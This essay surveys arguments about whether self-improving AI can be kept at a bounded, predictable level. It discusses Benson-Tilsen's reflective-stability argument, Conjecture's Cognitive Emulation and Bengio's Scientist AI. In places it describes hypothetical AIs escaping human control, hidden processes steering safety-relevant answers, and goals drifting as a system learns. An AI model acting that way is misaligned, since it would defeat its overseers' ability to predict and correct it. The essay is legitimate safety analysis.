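Researchers have also tried to let models update their own weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues gave short passages to a model with seven billion weights. The model wrote study notes on each passage, such as a list of its implications. The researchers trained the model on these notes, then asked it questions about the passage without showing it the text. They also taught the model to write more useful notes by rewarding it for those that led to better answers.

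When the researchers trained the model only on the passages, it answered 33.5% of the questions correctly. Adding its own notes raised this to 39.7%, and after two rounds of learning to write better notes, it reached 47.0%. That was slightly more than the 46.3% it achieved with notes by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model.

This is a small example of a system learning how to learn, which Benson-Tilsen expects of a strong mind. But most of what it retained was information from the passages, so in his terms it was closer to copying than to creativity. The researchers also set up the learning procedure and could stop it at any time. As the model learned from one passage after another, its answers about the earlier ones got worse, because the new changes interfered with the old ones. A system like this could keep learning for as long as it ran and still level off once it lost knowledge as fast as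 it gained it.

Solving the problem of forgetting would not necessarily lead to runaway growth either. Benson-Tilsen believes that closing the right feedback loop could set it off, but in the discussion around *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood*, he warns that many people underestimate what that would take. He compares their expectations to clicker games, where each breakthrough seems to unlock endless growth, but the growth soon runs out and the player is stuck at a slightly higher level. He expects that a breakthrough will eventually lead to growth that doesn't run out, though "not necessarily automatically the first time or the fifth time".

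## What the argument means for plans to keep AI at a bounded level

If the argument of *A strong mind continues its trajectory of creativity* is sound, people who want a useful AI that stays at a fixed level may not be able to get one. An AI strong enough for their task may go on improving as it works, and one whose improvement they can switch off may be too weak.

The dilemma arises only if the task requires a strong mind, and people disagree about which tasks do. In *Bounded Alignment* (2025), Ali Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, argues that even a robot waiter or nursing-home attendant would need creativity, autonomy and lifelong learning, since without them it would keep making bad choices and asking for instructions. He concludes that the qualities that make general AI useful also make it unsafe, because years of learning could erase its "factory settings" for good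 behaviour. He thinks the best we can hope for is an AI whose behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects.

Minai starts from the study of animal intelligence, so he gives Benson-Tilsen some independent support. But his list of requirements seems too long. Language models with fixed weights already do useful work in many fields, including some original mathematics, and a robot waiter that learned nothing from one day to the next could presumably still carry plates.

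### Narrow systems

Benson-Tilsen uses AlphaZero as an example of a system that is safe because it is narrow. Nobody has to understand why it chooses a particular move. Nobody has to stop it from improving either, because even after a thousand years of training it would still only play board games. A plan that relies on narrowness limits what the AI thinks about and doesn't need to limit its growth.

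A single scientific field might have such a limit, even though science as a whole does not. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that most research stays within one domain, so specialised systems may be enough for now. The best-known example is predicting how proteins fold. For problems that need a more creative, general system, the paper suggests building one first and using it to train narrow ones. The dilemma would then apply to the general system, which somebody would have to keep safe.

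People could also combine narrow systems into something broader. Benson-Tilsen gives the example of instructions for making a nuclear weapon from junk in a garage. Each idea in the instructions might be harmless alone, but together they would let anyone make the weapon at home, and nobody knows how to enforce a ban on such a weapon.

The large search problem that tsvibt thought might end the period of acute danger would also be a job for a narrow system. To design a protein by search, people would write down a criterion, such as binding to a certain molecule, and a program would try candidates until one met it. The program would produce something new without gaining any understanding it could use elsewhere.

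People who hope that a bounded AI will protect the world from unbounded ones must choose a problem for it whose solution would do that. A protein that cured a disease would be valuable, but it would not stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. Every plan that Benson-Tilsen could describe for ending the danger required understanding that people did not yet have. This difficulty does not affect a hospital that only wants the cure.

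### Systems held near human ability

In February 2023 Conjecture, an AI company in London, announced a plan called Cognitive Emulation. The company wanted to build "predictably boundable systems" that stayed within the range of human ability, and then use them on harder problems, including how to align much stronger AI. Such a system would be good at chess for the same reasons people are. Engineers would build it from simpler parts they understood, copying the steps of human reasoning without simulating the brain's neurons.

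Conjecture used "Magic" to mean computation that works although nobody knows how, which covers most of modern machine learning. The company expected to need some Magic, but wanted to use as little as possible and keep track of where it was, much as Rust programmers label code that lacks the language's usual guarantees about memory. Conjecture hoped that engineers who knew what each part did could then predict what the whole system would be able to do. Nobody could do this with GPT-3, a 2020 language model whose users were still discovering new abilities long after its release.

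This directly answers Benson-Tilsen's point that the makers of neural networks do not know where a network's new ideas come from. If engineers understood every part of a mind, they might be able to find the source of its creativity and limit it.

But human ability is not fixed. One reader of the announcement pointed out that people were bad at arithmetic until they had positional numerals, in which the 3 in 35 stands for thirty, and then became surprisingly good at it. An AI that did science for the same reasons people do would have the same source of new understanding, and it could run faster and for longer than any person. Conjecture relied on our long experience of minds in the ordinary range, and did not claim that human thinking would stay safe through 100,000 years of self-improvement.

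The limit would therefore have to come from something other than the resemblance to humans. Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, acknowledged this in an interview with the Future of Life Institute. He expected that people could make such a system superhumanly intelligent just by "changing variables", and said that if they did, the plan would fail and everyone would die. A critic who quoted him compared the system to an all-powerful genie handcuffed in a locked vault, and warned that other developers might copy the design without its safeguards.

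The criticism seems right, though a limit that people impose is still useful if they can check it. Limits on speed and the number of copies would slow a growing mind. To stop the growth, engineers would also have to limit what the system remembers, which again raises the question of whether it could still do the job.

Other readers doubted that the method would work, because researchers had tried to build AI from understandable parts before deep learning and had done much worse than deep learning later did. Conjecture admitted that its route was slower, and compared the choice to one between AlphaZero and Deep Blue. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, took a great deal of specialised human work and was far weaker than AlphaZero.

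### Systems without goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI. They think an AI needs three things to escape human control: intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals. Their design restricts how the system can act and tries to eliminate its goals, but lets its intelligence grow.

Scientist AI would have two parts. A world model proposes theories that might explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to estimate how probable an answer is. Each theory gets a weight that depends on how simple it is and how well it fits the data. Suppose one theory has a weight of 75% and gives a drug a 20% chance of causing harm, while another has a weight of 25% and gives it a 60% chance. The system would answer 30%, the weighted average.

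The safety of this design does not depend on capability staying fixed. Bengio and colleagues expect the system to become safer with more computing power, because each question has one correct probability given the data and starting assumptions, and more computation should bring its answer closer to that probability. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the approach as an attempt to "channel capability growth into explanatory competence" and away from open-ended agency.

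But the design does separate learning from use. Every question goes to a fresh instance with no memory of earlier questions. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, add that the consequences of an answer must never feed back into the training run that produced the system. People may record them only as data for a later run. Knowledge would grow in rounds, in which the system suggests theories and experiments, people carry out the experiments, and the results go into the next dataset. People could stop between any two rounds. In Benson-Tilsen's terms, the source of new understanding would remain distal.

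It is uncertain whether such a system could originate much. Its designers compare the search for theories to looking for mountains with only an altimeter. The system can measure the height wherever it stands, but it may miss the highest peak unless it visits every spot. They suggest ensuring that it at least considers the theories scientists have already proposed. In 2025 they noted that researchers had tried the relevant methods only on short theories in particular fields.

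More fundamentally, Benson-Tilsen thinks that a mind has to investigate autonomously to gain a lot of new understanding, and that such investigation may be impossible to separate from agency. He asks what sort of entity would ever come up with the idea of investigating truth in general. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues put any agency needed "for creative thought" into separate, auditable software around the predictor. Their safety argument covers only the predictor, so if Benson-Tilsen is right, the creative part of the system would have no safety guarantee.

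For the predictor itself, they offer a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous one:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of possible predictors with similar training scores. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. For illustration, if *R* were one in a million and *C* were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a thousand. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and *C* to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers.

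Someone could still turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking it how to achieve a goal, acting on the answers and feeding the results into the next question. Its designers acknowledge this and say that preventing it will take security measures and laws as well as technical safeguards.

### Why growth makes a mind hard to predict

People who judge a mind to be safe rely on what they know about it. In a long set of notes completed in March 2023, Benson-Tilsen argues that the mind's growth undermines this knowledge. The simplest reason is that it may have revised the part that people examined.

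A part of a system can start to behave differently when its surroundings change, even if the part stays the same. For example, if a payroll program uses separate code to convert currencies and someone alters that code, the unchanged program will pay people different amounts. Likewise, an AI could keep the same goal but adopt a new way of making decisions, and then pursue the goal by very different means.

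Observers may also lack the background to follow what a mind is thinking. Anyone listening to set theorists talk can tell that they are reasoning about something, but most of us could not say whether the reasoning was valid. We could study set theory to catch up. But a mind that kept producing concepts new to humanity would leave its observers further behind as it ran, and each new concept could change the meaning of older ones the observers had understood.

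We can rely on people whose knowledge we lack. Benson-Tilsen doesn't know how a plumber does the work, but knows that the plumber can fix a faulty valve and can't soundproof a room. That is enough because a plumber's abilities change little between visits.

Continued growth does not by itself imply hostile goals. A mind could become impossible to predict and remain harmless, or treat people better as it came to understand them better. But tests that its makers ran before it grew may no longer provide much evidence about the mind.

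### The argument about reflective stability

Growth could also remove the safety features themselves, as Benson-Tilsen argued in June 2024 in *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood*. In full, the argument has six steps:

1. A highly capable mind has a source of knowledge.
2. This source involves deep change.
3. A lot of deep change means that strong pursuits of goals are acting on everything in the mind.
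4. Under those conditions, nothing in the mind lasts unless it has to.
5. So anyone who wants a feature to last, such as the fact that the machine does not kill everyone, must know what kinds of feature can last.
6. Whatever settles the mind's goals must also be something that actively keeps itself in place.

Benson-Tilsen allows for exceptions and "possible escape routes". Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, replied that the argument was not clear enough to analyse, especially steps 2 and 3. Kwa agreed that people had found reflective stability confusing, and thought this was a reason to develop such ideas in a more grounded way.

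Step 3 needs more support. Evolution has changed living things deeply without pursuing any goal, so deep change can happen without the forces that Benson-Tilsen describes. His 2023 notes give a more careful version, in which the pressure is strong to the extent that a mind uses its own abilities to modify itself. This version is easier to accept, but it doesn't cover minds that change only when people retrain them.

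Benson-Tilsen himself raised a possible counterexample, a Bayesian reasoner, which seems to be a mind that can learn without limit and still keep a fixed core. It gives each hypothesis a probability, then raises or lowers it according to how well the hypothesis predicted the data. Its beliefs may change completely while the rule for updating them stays the same.

He answers that such changes are not deep, because deep change alters what people had taken to be the mind's basic design. For example, a program written with a list labelled "hypotheses" might come to do its real thinking elsewhere, so that the list no longer held the ideas the program was considering. The fixed rule would still be in the code, but people could no longer use it to understand how the mind worked.

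This reply matters for Scientist AI, which is supposed to use Bayesian reasoning. Bengio and colleagues concede that the network could contain a hidden process that produces coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. But their predictor does not rewrite itself between training runs, so the danger would have to come from what training produced. Benson-Tilsen's argument is stronger against an AI that reorganises itself as it works.

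A commenter found it hard to believe that an extremely capable mind would keep rebuilding itself from the ground up. Benson-Tilsen said he had no idea what happens in the limit, but guessed that whatever determines a mind's ultimate effects would eventually become stable in some important ways. If so, the open problem is how to make sure that the goals that become stable are good.

### Ways through

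One way to live with a growing mind is to know what it ultimately wants. A spectator who cannot predict Kasparov's moves can still predict that he will beat an amateur, because all his ingenuity goes towards winning. Similarly, if people knew that an AI fundamentally wanted only one thing, they could expect it to use any new understanding to that end. This approach gives up on bounding the AI's capability and depends entirely on its goal. The goal is also hard to verify. Almost any mind would want to gather resources and knowledge first, so minds with very different goals may behave alike for a long time.

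People could instead accept only answers they can check. For example, 8,051 is the product of two primes, 83 and 97. Anyone can check this by multiplying them, and no other pair of primes works, so whoever asked for the factors does not have to trust or understand the mind that found them. Benson-Tilsen agrees that a unique, verifiable answer makes the search behind it safe to ignore, provided the search program works perfectly. The method is less useful for tasks like designing a machine, where many designs would pass the same test. A test can confirm that a design does what people asked for, but it may miss something harmful the design also does.

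In reply to the 2024 argument, AI alignment researcher Seth Herd described another approach, in which people stay in charge of how an AI updates its goals and beliefs by building one that follows instructions or accepts correction. He thinks much work on aligning present-day AI already implicitly assumes this approach. He considers it viable, but warns that continual learning could change what a goal means even if nobody edits the goal. For example, an AI told to protect humans might learn that most of what people mean by "human" also applies to some artificial minds.

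People could control updates most easily in a system that learns in separate rounds, as Scientist AI would. If a mind revised its ideas by using them, people could not hold back the revisions without interrupting its work. Language models that keep written notes fall somewhere in between. A person can read the notes before the model uses them again, which is much easier than working out what a change to billions of weights has done.
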